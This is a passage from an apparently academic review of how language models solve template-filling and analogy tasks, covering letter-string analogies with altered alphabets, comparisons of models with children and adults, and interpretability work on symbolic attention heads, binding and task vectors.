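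The preprint doesn't explain the discrepancy. The long-filler prompts may actually have had only one slot each, like the prompts in the two rows above them in the same table. Equal lengths may also have made the task easier. If every filler in the example and the cue has three symbols, a model can get the right answer by copying symbols from fixed positions, without finding any boundaries. Either way, the 89% for ten-symbol fillers shows that GPT-4 could copy long strings fairly reliably, but it isn't good evidence that GPT-4 could handle long fillers in templates with several slots of varying length.

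Increasing the number of examples from one to four raised accuracy from 75% to 96%. This gain is much too large to be sampling error, and it is expected from the earlier analysis of decoders and ambiguous examples. Accuracy was 92% with ten examples, but the decline is within sampling error, so it is weak evidence for Smolensky and colleagues' suggestion that four examples is the best number.

**Symbols.** Compared with its score on lower-case nonsense, GPT-4 did 13 points better with English words and 21 points worse with upper-case nonsense. Both differences are probably real, so GPT-4's procedure, unlike the hand-built network's, depended to some extent on which symbols were used. Smolensky and colleagues also describe the grammar as a significant help, but the 5-point gain could easily be chance.

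The last tests used cues that differed from the examples. With five ordinary examples, GPT-4 scored 95%. When the examples were in lower case and the cue in upper case, it scored 85%. When the examples had seven-symbol fillers and the cue had shorter ones, it scored 71%. It scored 84% in the reverse case, which the preprint lists under the English-word version. A rule that copied from fixed positions would fail on nearly every prompt that changed the filler length and had more than one slot. GPT-4 must often have located the fillers more flexibly, although changes of length still caused errors.

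### Letter strings and altered alphabets

The preprint has no human scores for comparison. Most comparisons of models with people on unfamiliar patterns use letter-string analogies, which Douglas Hofstadter devised for studying how people make analogies. A typical problem is

`a b c d` → `a b c e`, `i j k l` → ?

and most people answer `i j k m`. This asks for more than a template in the sense used so far. A solver can copy `i j k`, but the `m` is nowhere in the two strings and has to come from knowing what follows `l`.

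In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave letter-string analogy problems to GPT-3 and to 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The problems used six transformations: extending a sequence, replacing the last letter with its successor, replacing the first with its predecessor, removing a repeated letter, repairing a sequence and sorting. In harder versions, the string to be completed also differed from the example in up to three ways, such as being longer or running backwards. GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types of problem, and the researchers concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model.

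Models may do well on letter-string problems because the ordinary alphabet is everywhere in their training data. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested for this kind of reliance on familiar conditions by changing the usual conditions of familiar tasks, for instance by asking for arithmetic in base 9. GPT-4 and other models scored above chance on most of these counterfactual tasks, but Wu and colleagues concluded that the models relied partly on behaviour specific to the usual conditions. Damian Hodel and Jevin West applied the idea to letter strings in *Response* (2023), using a reordered alphabet and steps of two letters instead of one. GPT-3 did worse on these problems than on the standard ones.

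Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran the largest test of this kind in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They made 28 alphabets by reordering 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and others from symbols that aren't letters. Each prompt to a model included the full alphabet. For example, `a u c d` becomes `a u c e` when `u` and `b` are exchanged. Lewis and Mitchell gave the problems to 263 people recruited online and to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

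| Percentage correct, all alphabets | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest problems | 75.4 | 48.8 | 35.0 | 45.2 |
| One added difference | 35.8 | 33.3 | 17.5 | 27.1 |
| Two added differences | 31.7 | 19.4 | 13.1 | 21.9 |
| Three added differences | 26.0 | 16.0 | 7.8 | 19.5 |

(The last two rows leave out the symbol alphabets, as does GPT-3's score in the second row.)

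On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell when the alphabet changed, most of all with symbols. On the hardest problems, both people and models did badly with every alphabet. With the ordinary alphabet, Lewis and Mitchell's GPT-3 results were similar to the original ones, but their online participants did better on the simplest problems than the students had. Whether a model "beats people" on those problems therefore depends partly on which people take the test.

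Lewis and Mitchell argue that a solver with a robust abstract procedure should do about as well on the variants as on the originals. This holds only if the variants require no extra work. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the variants do require extra work. To find the letter two places after `v` in a shuffled alphabet, a solver has to find `v` in a list and count, and language models were known to count badly. On this view, the test had revealed a weakness in counting rather than in analogy.

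Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 write and run code, which it mostly used to look up letters' positions in the alphabet it was given. It then did about as well as people, and almost equally well with a second, newly made alphabet. It still got 50 of 120 problems wrong, including nine of the ten that asked it to extend a sequence with a step of two. In those nine, it assumed the step was one instead of using code to measure it.

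Those nine errors are fairly good evidence that counting mattered. But the two setups differed in more than the ability to count. Ordinary GPT-4 was prompted to give only the answer, whereas GPT-4 with code usually reasoned at length first, so some of the improvement may have come from the reasoning. The same caveat applies to the Templatic Generation Task, where the model was also instructed to give only the final answer.

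Lewis and Mitchell had also checked whether the models understood the altered alphabets by asking for the letter just before or after a given one. The models mostly answered correctly, though this doesn't show that they could reliably find neighboring letters as part of a larger problem.

### Children, adults and symbol lists

A later study tested whether each model knew the order of the characters and whether it could use that order. In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) gave five simple letter-string problems to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models. They then repeated the problems with Greek letters and with a list of keyboard symbols. In the symbol version, if `* @` becomes `* %`, because `%` follows `@` in the list, then `~ $` should become `~ {`. The models received their earlier questions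 and answers with each new problem, so they had the same chance to learn from them as people did.

| Percentage correct | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

GPT-4o scored about as well as the adults and much better than the children on problems in the Latin alphabet. When the problems used symbols instead, the children's scores hardly changed, but every model fell behind them.

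Stevenson and colleagues then asked the models directly for the symbols one or two places before or after a given one. Claude 3.5 did similarly well with all three alphabets, so not knowing the order can't explain its decline from 68% to 46%. Llama 3.1 405B did poorly with the symbol list on this test too, so Webb and colleagues' explanation is much more plausible for Llama. The models evidently failed for different reasons, which a single verdict on whether language models can do analogies would hide.

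Unfamiliar symbols did not always cause trouble. Lewis and Mitchell tested GPT-4 on three-by-three grids of digits, where the solver had to find the pattern in the rows and columns and fill in one missing cell. GPT-4 got 81.0% right with digits and 79.2% with arbitrary symbols in their place. People got 71.5% and 70.4%. The symbol version left out patterns in which numbers go up or down, so the solver didn't need to know the order of the symbols, only which of the symbols already in the grid belonged in the empty cell.

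When Lewis and Mitchell moved the empty cell from the bottom right corner to a random place, GPT-4's score fell to 47.7%, while people scored 77.1%. GPT-4 could correctly say where the gap was, at least in a simple grid. The drop is likely because a cell in the bottom right corner is the next item in the text, which is what a language model learns to predict, while filling a gap in the middle also requires using what comes after it. For the template account, this suggests that success with new symbols may depend on the pattern appearing in a familiar layout.

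### Four causes of a wrong answer

Scores alone don't show why a model failed. For Swap, where the cue is `Q F G V J K L A` and the correct continuation is `J K L V F G`, at least four different things could go wrong:

| Cause | A possible wrong answer | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong template | `F G V J K L` | The same rearrangement appears with other fillers |
| Right template, wrong filler | `J K L V B C` | The order of slots is right, but their contents are not |
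| Tokenisation | `JK L V F G` | The error disappears when every symbol is a single token |
| Ambiguous prompt | `D E V B C` | The error disappears when the prompt rules out the other reading |

The answers in the table are only illustrations, and the same wrong answer can have several causes. A model may answer `J K V F G` because it found the right slots but lost a symbol while copying, or because it used the crude fixed-order rule discussed earlier, which ignores where fillers end. A researcher could distinguish these causes by varying the lengths of the cue's fillers. The crude rule would fail in the same predictable way, whereas copying errors would presumably vary.

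Webb and colleagues looked for wrong templates by reading the wrong answers. In one sorting problem, the alphabet began `x y l k w` and also contained the run `j r q a h`. The example turned `x k l y w` into `x y l k w`, and the new string was `h r q a j`. The intended answer was `j r q a h`, but the example also fits the rule "exchange the second and fourth letters", which gives `h a q r j`.

This second rule is a template with five one-symbol slots and the map $\varphi = (1, 4, 3, 2, 5)$, but the scoring counted following it as an error. A letter-string test can therefore penalize a model for filling a template correctly when the researchers had a more abstract rule in mind.

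Of the 50 errors that GPT-4 made with code, 23 (46%) followed some valid alternative rule. For people in an earlier version of Lewis and Mitchell's study, the figure was 39%. But GPT-4's cases came almost entirely from two types of problem. Sixteen came from repairing a sequence, where it got all 20 problems wrong, and six came from sorting. So GPT-4 often followed a consistent rule when it was wrong, but mainly on the types of problem where such a rule was available.

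**Wrong fillers.** These are easiest to identify when the right form can go with the wrong content. Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, included problems that happen to do this. One of them pairs words with symbols:

| Word | Symbols |
|---|---|
| pants | `H # H` |
| glove | `X # X` |
| torso | `V` |
| foot | `Z` |
| head | `M` |
| shirt | `V # V` |
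| hat | ? |

The shirt example shows that a garment is written as its body part's symbol, a `#`, and the body part's symbol again. A hat goes on a head, so the answer is `M # M`. The answer `Z # Z` would have the right template but the wrong filler, while `H` alone would have the wrong template. Someone who ignored the words would be guessing among about four reasonable answers and would be right a quarter of the time.

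Students and Claude 3 Opus gave the intended answer about 70% of the time on problems like this, compared with about 35% for GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B. Sorting the wrong answers by form and content would show whether these two models missed the pattern or followed it but chose the wrong body part.

A tokeniser may encode a string such as `JP` as one token or two, and may encode it differently when a space comes before it. A head that matches identical tokens won't match two copies of a symbol if their tokens differ. This might be part of why GPT-4 did worse with upper-case strings, but the capital letters could also have been easier to confuse with the markers `Q` and `A`.

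The tests so far don't isolate the effect of tokenisation. English words usually have convenient tokens, but they also have meanings, and either could explain why GPT-4 scores better with them. A proper test would keep the template and filler lengths fixed and compare nonsense symbols that are single tokens with ones that take several. It would also include a plain copying task as a control. GPT-4 scored 96% to 100% on single-slot templates with lower-case strings, which is close to such a control and suggests that it had little difficulty copying them. There is no equivalent result for upper-case strings.

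Tokenisation also complicates the comparison with children. People in that study saw Greek letters, while the models read the same problems with the letters written as names, such as "alpha" and "beta", because the models could reliably list the alphabet in that form.

The models weren't told the rules that make one example enough to identify the template, so they could have treated the example's answer as a constant. GPT-4 seems to have rarely done this, since it scored 96% on prompts with a single one-symbol slot, where that misreading is most likely. Longer prompts allow other misreadings, such as mistaking part of a filler for a delimiter.

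Adding the grammar to the instruction was an incomplete test of whether ambiguity caused the errors, because the added text described how slots and delimiters alternate but left out the ban on repeated symbols. GPT-4's small gain from the grammar therefore doesn't show that ambiguity was unimportant. Extra examples helped far more, but they could help with several of the four causes at once. A cleaner test would state all the rules in plain English and compare the results with those from the same prompt without the rules.

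### The same answer by different routes

A correct answer, much like a wrong one, can come from different procedures. Musker and colleagues show this with a simpler kind of problem. A student or model sees that "square" goes with `C C C`, "rectangle" with `c c c` and "circle" with `C C`, and has to say what goes with "oval". The expected answer is `c c`. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B did not do significantly worse on these problems than students at Brown University.

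A solver can find the answer by reasoning that a rectangle is a stretched square, an oval is a stretched circle, and stretching turns capitals into lowercase letters. A solver can also ignore the words and continue the pattern in the symbols. When Musker and colleagues removed the words, students and GPT-4 still gave the expected answer about 90% of the time, and Claude 3 about 80%. Success on the original problems is therefore no evidence that a solver used the words' meanings.

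Students and models responded differently to prompt changes that left the answer the same. When unrelated words such as "banana" and "fireplace" replaced the shapes, accuracy fell from its level on the original problems by only about 15 points for students, but by about 50 for Claude 3 and 60 for GPT-4. These two models could do the task without any words, but they couldn't ignore unhelpful ones. Only eight students took that version, though six others had similar results on a version that also shuffled the rows. When the researchers kept the meaningful words but shuffled the rows, all three models got significantly worse, but students did not.

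Musker and colleagues conclude that the best models can match people on these tasks but probably do so in a different way. In their second experiment, where the symbols depended on properties such as an animal's number of legs, the best model did at least as well as the students in every condition. It did better on the problems that combined two properties, which the students found hardest.

How strongly a correct answer suggests more than token matching depends on the task. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) compared language models with n-gram models, which predict the next token by matching short runs of earlier tokens. The language models did worse on simple, randomly generated language tasks. A moderately good score on these tasks would therefore not be evidence that a language model did more than match tokens.

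Fully correct answers on the Templatic Generation Task are more informative. Exact token matching always misses at least the opening symbol, as it did on Swap, so GPT-4 could not have scored 75% by literal copying alone. The score does not show whether GPT-4 worked out delimiters and slots as PARSE does, used rougher cues such as position and punctuation, or used each method on some prompts.

Scores will become less useful for answering this question as models improve. A current model that can reason at length or run code might write a short program to parse the prompt and then copy the program's output. It would get a perfect score, but that score would not show whether its attention heads can fill a template unaided. To test that ability, researchers would have to require an immediate answer, use cues for which the rival procedures give different results, and examine the activations that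 produce the answer.

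## Which circuits in trained models follow abstract patterns?

The most detailed evidence from inside trained models comes from a task much simpler than Swap. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used three-item sequences that follow one of two rules. Under the ABA rule, the third item repeats the first, and under the ABB rule, it repeats the second. (A and B stand for roles here and never appear in the prompts themselves.) A typical prompt has three lines:

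```
iac ^ ilege ^ iac
ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
ks ^ ixe ^
```

The first two lines are examples and the third is the cue. Both examples follow ABA, so the correct continuation is `ks`. The items are random tokens from the model's vocabulary, so knowing which tokens usually go together doesn't help. In 1999, Gary Marcus and colleagues used such patterns to argue that people process symbols.

A literal induction head can't solve this prompt, because the right answer isn't among the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token, `^`. Those were `ilege`, `iac`, `yi`, `ptest` and `ixe`. Yet Llama-3.1 70B, the model Yang and colleagues studied most closely, got 95% of such prompts right with two examples. Guessing between the cue's two items would give 50%.

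### From tokens to roles and back

Yang and colleagues propose that three kinds of attention head do the task, one after another:

| Stage | Position where it acts | What it attends to | What it adds there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction heads, early layers | the second `iac` and the second `ptest` | the earlier copy of the same token | role A |
| Symbolic induction heads, middle layers | the final `^` | the last items of the two examples | a prediction that the next role is A |
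| Retrieval heads, later layers | the final `^` | `ks`, the cue's item in role A | the token `ks` |

The first stage needs a head whose output depends on which tokens match but not on what the tokens are. An attention head can do this if its queries and keys encode tokens while its values encode only each token's place in its line. Write $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the encodings of first and second place. At the third item, the head puts nearly all its weight on the matching item, so it retrieves

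$$\sum_j \alpha_{3j}\, W_V\, p_j \;\approx\; \begin{cases} W_V\, p_1 & \text{under ABA} \\ W_V\, p_2 & \text{under ABB.} \end{cases}$$

The result is the same for `iac`, `ptest` or any other token. Yang and colleagues took the idea from the Abstractor, a modified transformer that Altabaa and colleagues designed in 2024. The Abstractor's attention values are separate learned vectors, so the tokens can't influence them. An ordinary transformer doesn't have this restriction, so it would have to learn to keep the tokens from influencing its values.

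Symbolic induction heads then predict the role of the next item. Both examples ended with an item in role A, so the heads predict that the third line will too. Retrieval heads reverse the first stage by finding the item in the predicted role and copying its token. The predicted role works like a pointer in a computer program, since it gives the location of the answer rather than the answer itself.

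### Changing the role or the token

To find these heads, Yang and colleagues patched activations between pairs of prompts. The pairs had to separate roles from tokens, which go together in any single prompt. They used two contrasts, shown here for the same original prompt and without the `^` symbols.

| | Change the rule, keep the answer | Keep the rule, change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | `iac ilege iac`, `ptest yi ptest`, `ks ixe` | `iac ilege iac`, `ptest yi ptest`, `ks ixe` |
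| Prompt that supplies the activation | `ilege iac iac`, `yi ptest ptest`, `ixe ks` | `iac ilege iac`, `ptest yi ptest`, `ixe ks` |
| Correct answers to the two prompts | `ks` and `ks` | `ks` and `ixe` |
| Answer after patching in a role | `ixe` | `ks` |
| Answer after patching in a token | `ks` | `ixe` |

In the first contrast, each example ends in the same token in both prompts, but that token has role A in one and role B in the other. Patching an activation that encodes only the token should change nothing, while patching one that encodes the role should make the model treat the original prompt as ABB and complete `ks ixe` with `ixe`. Because `ixe` is the wrong answer to both prompts, the model can't produce it by taking over the other prompt's answer.

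In the second contrast, both prompts follow ABA, so patching in a role doesn't change the answer, but patching in the retrieved token changes it to `ixe`.

The researchers measured how far a patch moved the model toward the expected new answer. Write $\ell$ for the model's logits (the scores that it converts into probabilities) before patching, and $\ell^*$ for the logits after patching. For a patch that should change `ks` to `ixe`, the score is

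$$s = \bigl[\ell^*(\texttt{ixe}) - \ell^*(\texttt{ks})\bigr] - \bigl[\ell(\texttt{ixe}) - \ell(\texttt{ks})\bigr].$$

A score of 1 means that the patch multiplied the odds of `ixe` over `ks` by $e$, or about 2.7.

In Llama-3.1 70B, changing the rule had an effect in early layers, mostly at the last item of each example, and in middle layers at the final `^`. Changing the answer had its effect in later layers, also at the final `^`. The three-stage account predicts these locations and this order.

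Yang and colleagues then patched the heads one at a time and kept the relatively few whose scores were too high to be chance, after correcting for the thousands of heads tested. The highest scores were roughly 0.5 for symbol abstraction heads and roughly 1 for the other two kinds, so each stage seems to depend on several heads, none of which determines the answer alone. The three kinds of head overlapped little.

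Symbolic induction heads were also mostly different from ordinary induction heads, with a correlation of only 0.11 between the two scores across all the heads in the model. Olsson and colleagues had suggested that some induction heads behave abstractly because they read more abstract representations. That may be true of the heads they found, but in this task the model mostly used other heads to predict roles. Symbolic induction heads overlapped much more with the heads that produce function vectors, which the next section covers.

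### What the heads attend to and encode

Patching shows where information about roles or tokens affects the answer, but not how a head obtains that information. Attention patterns help show how. Symbol abstraction heads attended from the third item to the first under ABA and to the second under ABB. This pattern was sharper in the second example than in the first. At the final `^`, symbolic induction heads attended to the last items of the examples, while retrieval heads attended to the cue's first item under ABA and its second under ABB.

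Yang and colleagues also tested what the heads' vectors encode. They measured how similar each head's vectors were across many prompts, then correlated these similarities with those expected if the vectors encoded only roles, and with those expected if they encoded only tokens. Each cell below gives the correlation for roles, then for tokens.

| Heads | Queries | Keys | Values | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
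| Symbol abstraction | 0.30, 0.41 | 0.62, 0.22 | 0.67, 0.17 | 0.56, 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | tested separately | tested separately | 0.69, 0.19 | 0.69, 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.57, 0.06 | 0.50, 0.23 | 0.07, 0.55 | 0.11, 0.35 |

The retrieval heads fit the account well, since their queries encode roles and their values encode tokens. The symbol abstraction heads fit less well, because their keys should encode tokens but resemble the role pattern more. This may be because the first item of a line is always A and the second is always B, so at those two positions an encoding of position looks the same as an encoding of role. The keys could contain both the token and its position. Yang and colleagues describe them as a mixture.

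The outputs of the symbol abstraction heads also contain some information about tokens. To check whether part of the output doesn't depend on the tokens, the researchers trained a linear classifier to tell ABA from ABB using the heads' outputs, then tested it on prompts that shared none of the same tokens. Its accuracy was 98.6% for symbol abstraction heads and 98.1% for symbolic induction heads. So both types of head represent the rule in a form that carries over to new tokens.

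But the classifier can't show whether that form is a role or a label for the whole rule. With only two rules, the third item has role A exactly when the prompt follows ABA. The first patching contrast can't separate the two either, because it always changes both. The symbol abstraction heads look more like they encode roles, since they act at a particular token and attend to the item it repeats. The symbolic induction heads seem consistent with either reading, because outputting "the next role is A" and outputting "use the ABA rule" would have the same effect at the final `^`.

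Yang and colleagues tested two hypotheses about what the queries and keys of symbolic induction heads encode. These vectors might encode the role of the previous item, by analogy with ordinary induction heads, or a position within the line, such as "third item". Both hypotheses give the same predictions for ABA and ABB, so the researchers used the longer patterns AABA, ABCB and ABCC. For example, the fourth item of AABA and the third item of ABCB both follow an item in role B, but they are in different positions.

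| Vectors | Correlation with previous role | Correlation with place in the line |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Keys | 0.29 | 0.73 |

An explanation based on place in the line clearly fits these heads better than one based on the preceding role. They seem to look up which role came at this point in the earlier lines, rather than which role came after the current one, so "induction" is a slightly misleading name for what they do here.

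**Ablations.** When the researchers removed heads of each kind, starting with the highest-scoring, the probability that the model gave to the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead removed random heads, or the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of the model's heads before the probability fell to zero. This difference is much larger than in most of the ablations of ordinary induction heads described earlier.

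Yang and colleagues conclude that the heads are both sufficient and necessary for the task. Calling them necessary seems fair for each group as a whole. They are sufficient only in the paper's sense that changing their outputs changes the answer in a predictable way. Yang and colleagues didn't show that these heads could do the task without the rest of the network.

The representations also matched the role pattern a little less closely when the model got the answer wrong. The correlation fell from 0.52 to 0.47 for symbol abstraction heads and from 0.63 to 0.49 for symbolic induction heads. The larger drop in the symbolic induction heads suggests that some errors arise when the model combines the examples, after it has parsed them fairly well.

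### Other models and harder patterns

Yang and colleagues repeated the patching on 12 more open models, this time with ten examples per prompt. In all, they tested four GPT-2 models (124 million to 1.5 billion parameters), three Gemma-2 models (2 to 27 billion), four Qwen2.5 models (7 to 72 billion) and two Llama-3.1 models (8 and 70 billion). Outside the GPT-2 family, every model solved the task almost perfectly and had significant heads of all three kinds, in the expected order. Wessel has since traced the same three stages in three model families in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, mainly to see how they strengthen as the number of examples grows.

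The GPT-2 models did poorly. They had very few symbol abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB, which supports the link between those heads and the ability to follow abstract patterns. They did have heads with significant scores for the two later stages, so a significant score for symbolic induction doesn't show that a model has the whole circuit. The GPT-2 models were also older and smaller than the rest, so many other differences could explain their failures.

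The three stages also appeared in Llama-3.1 70B on two tasks that need more than repetition. The first used letter strings: a successor rule changes `[i j k]` to `[i j l]`, and a predecessor rule changes `[j k l]` to `[i k l]`. Both results start with `i` and end with `l`, so the researchers could again change the rule while keeping those two tokens the same. The second task used word pairs. "Lazy : idle" are synonyms and "energetic : idle" are antonyms, but both pairs end in the same word.

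With two examples, the model got 99.2% of the successor problems and 82.0% of the predecessor problems entirely right. It ranked the correct word above the one the opposite relation would give in 77.0% of synonym problems and 88.4% of antonym problems, where chance is 50%.

The tasks didn't always rely on the same heads. For symbolic induction, heads' scores on ABA and ABB had a correlation of 0.54, and their scores on the two letter-string rules had a correlation of 0.57. But their scores on synonyms and antonyms had a correlation of −0.63, so heads that mattered for one relation tended not to matter for the other. For retrieval heads, scores on the word pairs were almost unrelated to scores on ABA and ABB (−0.10), whereas a general-purpose symbol processor would presumably use the same retrieval heads for every rule. The evidence fits a shared procedure that different tasks seem to carry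 out with partly different heads better than it fits a single shared circuit.

### How a filler stays attached to its role

A retrieval head can find the item in role A only if something marks `ks` as having that role. Citing earlier work on binding, Yang and colleagues assume that the model adds a role vector to the residual stream at each item, but they didn't test this step directly.

The earlier work is by Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, who studied prompts such as "K lives in WA. J lives in MD. Where does J live?" They proposed that the model gives each fact an abstract identifier and includes it in the activations of both the person and the place. In simplified form, the activations for fact $k$ are

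$$Z_{\text{person}} = f(\text{person}) + u_k, \qquad Z_{\text{place}} = g(\text{place}) + w_k ,$$

where $f$ and $g$ encode the words, and $u_k$ and $w_k$ encode the identifier. To answer the question, the model finds J's identifier, which is 2, then finds the place that shares it.

Feng and Steinhardt's swap test distinguishes binding by identifier from lookup by position. When the activations of WA and MD are exchanged, so that each takes the other's position, the model still pairs J with MD because the identifier moves with the activation. If the model looked up J's home by its position in the prompt, it would answer WA. As a more direct test, Feng and Steinhardt also changed the identifiers while keeping the positions fixed.

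Two years later, *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) challenged the view that had become standard, which was that models retrieve bound items purely by position. It describes three mechanisms. For the question about J, they work roughly like this:

- A positional mechanism looks for the place in the second fact.
- A lexical mechanism uses content, and looks for whatever goes with "J".
- A reflexive mechanism follows a direct pointer to "MD" itself.

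The positional mechanism worked well for items near the beginning or end of the context but became diffuse and unreliable in the middle, where the other two mechanisms gave sharper signals. These results held across ten binding tasks and nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the swap test. The positional mechanism probably relies on a fact's place in the list, which an activation can record and still carry after being moved. A binding identifier could be such a record. The newer work adds that this record is too imprecise for models to find the right item in a long list, so they need other mechanisms as well.

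The finding might matter for long templates. After the final `A` in Swap, the model has to find `J K L`, but nothing in the prompt identifies it the way "J" identifies the fact about J. The model can use only the slot's position in the question or the `V` before it. If the lexical route is less useful here, and the model tracks position less precisely in the middle of a list, errors should cluster in the middle slots of long templates. GPT-4's accuracy falls from three slots to ten, which fits this prediction but fits an equal error rate in every slot just as well. Scoring each slot separately would distinguish the two explanations.

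Binding identifiers may emerge without a large language model, or even attention. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch, with and without attention, and found a sign of these identifiers in both kinds.

### Comparison with the hand-built network

Smolensky and colleagues published their preprint before Yang and colleagues reported the three-stage circuit, and they predicted more than the attention patterns described earlier. For each of 29 productions, they predicted that some head's input, query, key and value vectors would match the production's vectors after a linear transformation, which makes 116 further hypotheses. They also predicted that all the symbols in a constituent, such as the filler `J K L`, would have the same component in some subspace of the residual stream.

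Three of the productions have fairly close counterparts in the trained circuit.

P6 matches identical symbols and copies a field label that starts out as a position number. Symbol abstraction heads in trained models also match tokens and retrieve a position. But P6 copies a position in the whole prompt, so the hand-built network needs P8 to connect the example with the cue. The trained heads use positions within a line, which are already the same in every line.

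NextField1 and symbolic induction heads both use an earlier example to predict the next role. NextField1 finds its place by matching the latest field, while the trained heads mainly match positions in the line. The trained model gets the same result from a different query, so the specific prediction partly fails.

NextField2 and retrieval heads both use a predicted role to find an item in the cue, then copy the item. This is the closest of the three matches, and the similarity analysis supports it.

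These resemblances are after-the-fact comparisons, because Yang and colleagues studied a different task and didn't set out to test the hand-built network. The table shows how much of the list the evidence covers.

| Prediction | Closest evidence from trained models | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Some head's attention matches each production | Three kinds of head resemble three productions | Partly tested, on ABA and ABB only |
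| A head's vectors match the production's vectors after a linear transformation | Correlations with role and token patterns | Tested only loosely |
| All symbols in one constituent share a component in some subspace | A person and a place in the same fact share an identifier | Supported for whole facts, untested for fillers of several tokens |
| Constituents of the same type share a component in some subspace | A classifier for roles works on new tokens | Supported for one-token items |
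| Matching parts of queries and keys are related by a rotation or reflection | None in these experiments | Untested |

Smolensky and colleagues count Feng and Steinhardt's experiments as confirming the third prediction. They compare the identifiers in those experiments to their own region labels, since each fact is a region of the prompt. This comparison seems right, but filling a template also needs a slot label, to separate `J K L` from `F G` within one region, and none of the experiments here tested for one.

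Li and Webb ran a causal test much like the one the preprint proposed, using small trained networks on the ABA and ABB task. At the example's third item, they subtracted the average vector for one role and added the average vector for the other. In networks trained on sufficiently varied data, this switched nearly every answer to the opposite rule's answer. These networks had symbol abstraction heads, but they then applied the rule by rotating the residual stream instead of using the other two kinds of head. So even on this simple task, training can produce solutions other than the three-stage circuit.

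### Two earlier tokens or a whole template

In ABA and ABB patterns, the answer is always one of two earlier tokens, so the examples have to supply only one bit of information. Choosing among the 64 maps for a template with four question slots takes six bits, and the model must also find the delimiters and write fillers of any length.

More seriously, the fixed format allows a shortcut. Every item is one token and every line has the same layout. In `iac ^ ilege ^ iac`, the third item repeats the token four places before it, and in an ABB line it repeats the token two places before. The cue has the same spacing. A model could learn "copy from four places back" or "copy from two places back" without ever representing a slot.

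This shortcut would pass most of the tests. It works for any tokens, so a classifier could detect it and apply it to new prompts. Patching it from an ABB prompt into an ABA prompt would change `ks` to `ixe`. The similarity results also suggest that the heads rely heavily on position. Yang and colleagues might reasonably reply that using a position to refer to whatever token is there is already a simple form of variable. But it isn't yet a slot that can hold fillers of different lengths.

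The other tasks only partly answer the objection. Letter strings need a three-letter answer, but the letters are always in the same places. In *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models*, Al-Saeedi and Härmä (2025) trained small models on sequences that followed abstract templates, and found that two layers were enough to learn a template and continue it correctly. This makes a compact mechanism more plausible, but it doesn't show how a general language model handles a template that first appears in the prompt.

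The first patching contrast would carry over to Swap quite easily. The original prompt could be the usual one, with the example `Q B C V D E A D E V B C` and the cue `Q F G V J K L A`. The activation could come from a prompt whose template keeps the slots in order, with the example `Q D E V B C A D E V B C` and the cue `Q J K L V F G A`.

Both prompts have the same example answer and should continue with `J K L V F G`. If an activation at the final `A` encodes which slot comes next, patching it from the second prompt into the first should make the model begin with `F`, which is wrong for both prompts. A researcher could repeat the patch at the end of each filler to test the later choices.

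A model that copied from a fixed distance would fail on the first prompt even without a patch. In the prompt's example, `D` is three places before its copy in the answer, but in the cue, `J` is four places before the position the model has to fill. A model that answered correctly would have to track something closer to a slot, and the patches could show which heads do this.

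## What if the answer must be recalled or computed, not copied?

In the template account, every symbol in an answer is either a filler copied from the cue or a delimiter copied from the example. Many ordinary few-shot prompts need answers that can't be copied this way. Given "France: Paris, Spain:", a model should answer "Madrid", which it must recall because the word isn't in the prompt. Given "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", it should answer 7, which it must compute, for example by adding one to the sum.

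A natural way to cover such cases is to let the answer apply an operation to a slot's filler:

$$\texttt{Q}\; x \;\mapsto\; \texttt{A}\; g(x).$$

In the capitals prompt, $g$ maps a country to its capital, while in the Templatic Generation Task it leaves the filler unchanged. Whether this usefully describes trained models depends on how they represent $g$, which researchers had begun to study before anyone proposed the template account.

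### Task vectors and function vectors

Two groups working independently in 2023 found that a single vector can often replace the examples in a prompt. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that a model's earlier layers compress the examples $S$ into a vector $\theta$, and that its later layers apply $\theta$ to the cue $x$:

$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \theta(S)).$$

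To test this, they separated the two stages. They first ran the model on examples with a dummy cue, such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →", and recorded the residual stream at the last arrow, at a layer partway through the network. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" alone and patched in the recorded vector at the same layer. The vector couldn't contain anything about corn, and the second run had no examples to attend to. If the model answered "Yellow", it must have got the rule from the vector.

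Across 18 tasks and seven open models, this procedure kept about 80 to 90% of normal few-shot accuracy, compared with 10 to 20% when the model had neither examples nor a vector. The vector could also override examples of another task. When the examples picked the last item in a list but the vector came from a task of picking the first, the model picked the first item 78% of the time. Picking an item from a list is a very small template, so a task vector can evidently encode the choice of a slot, although every answer in these experiments was one token long.

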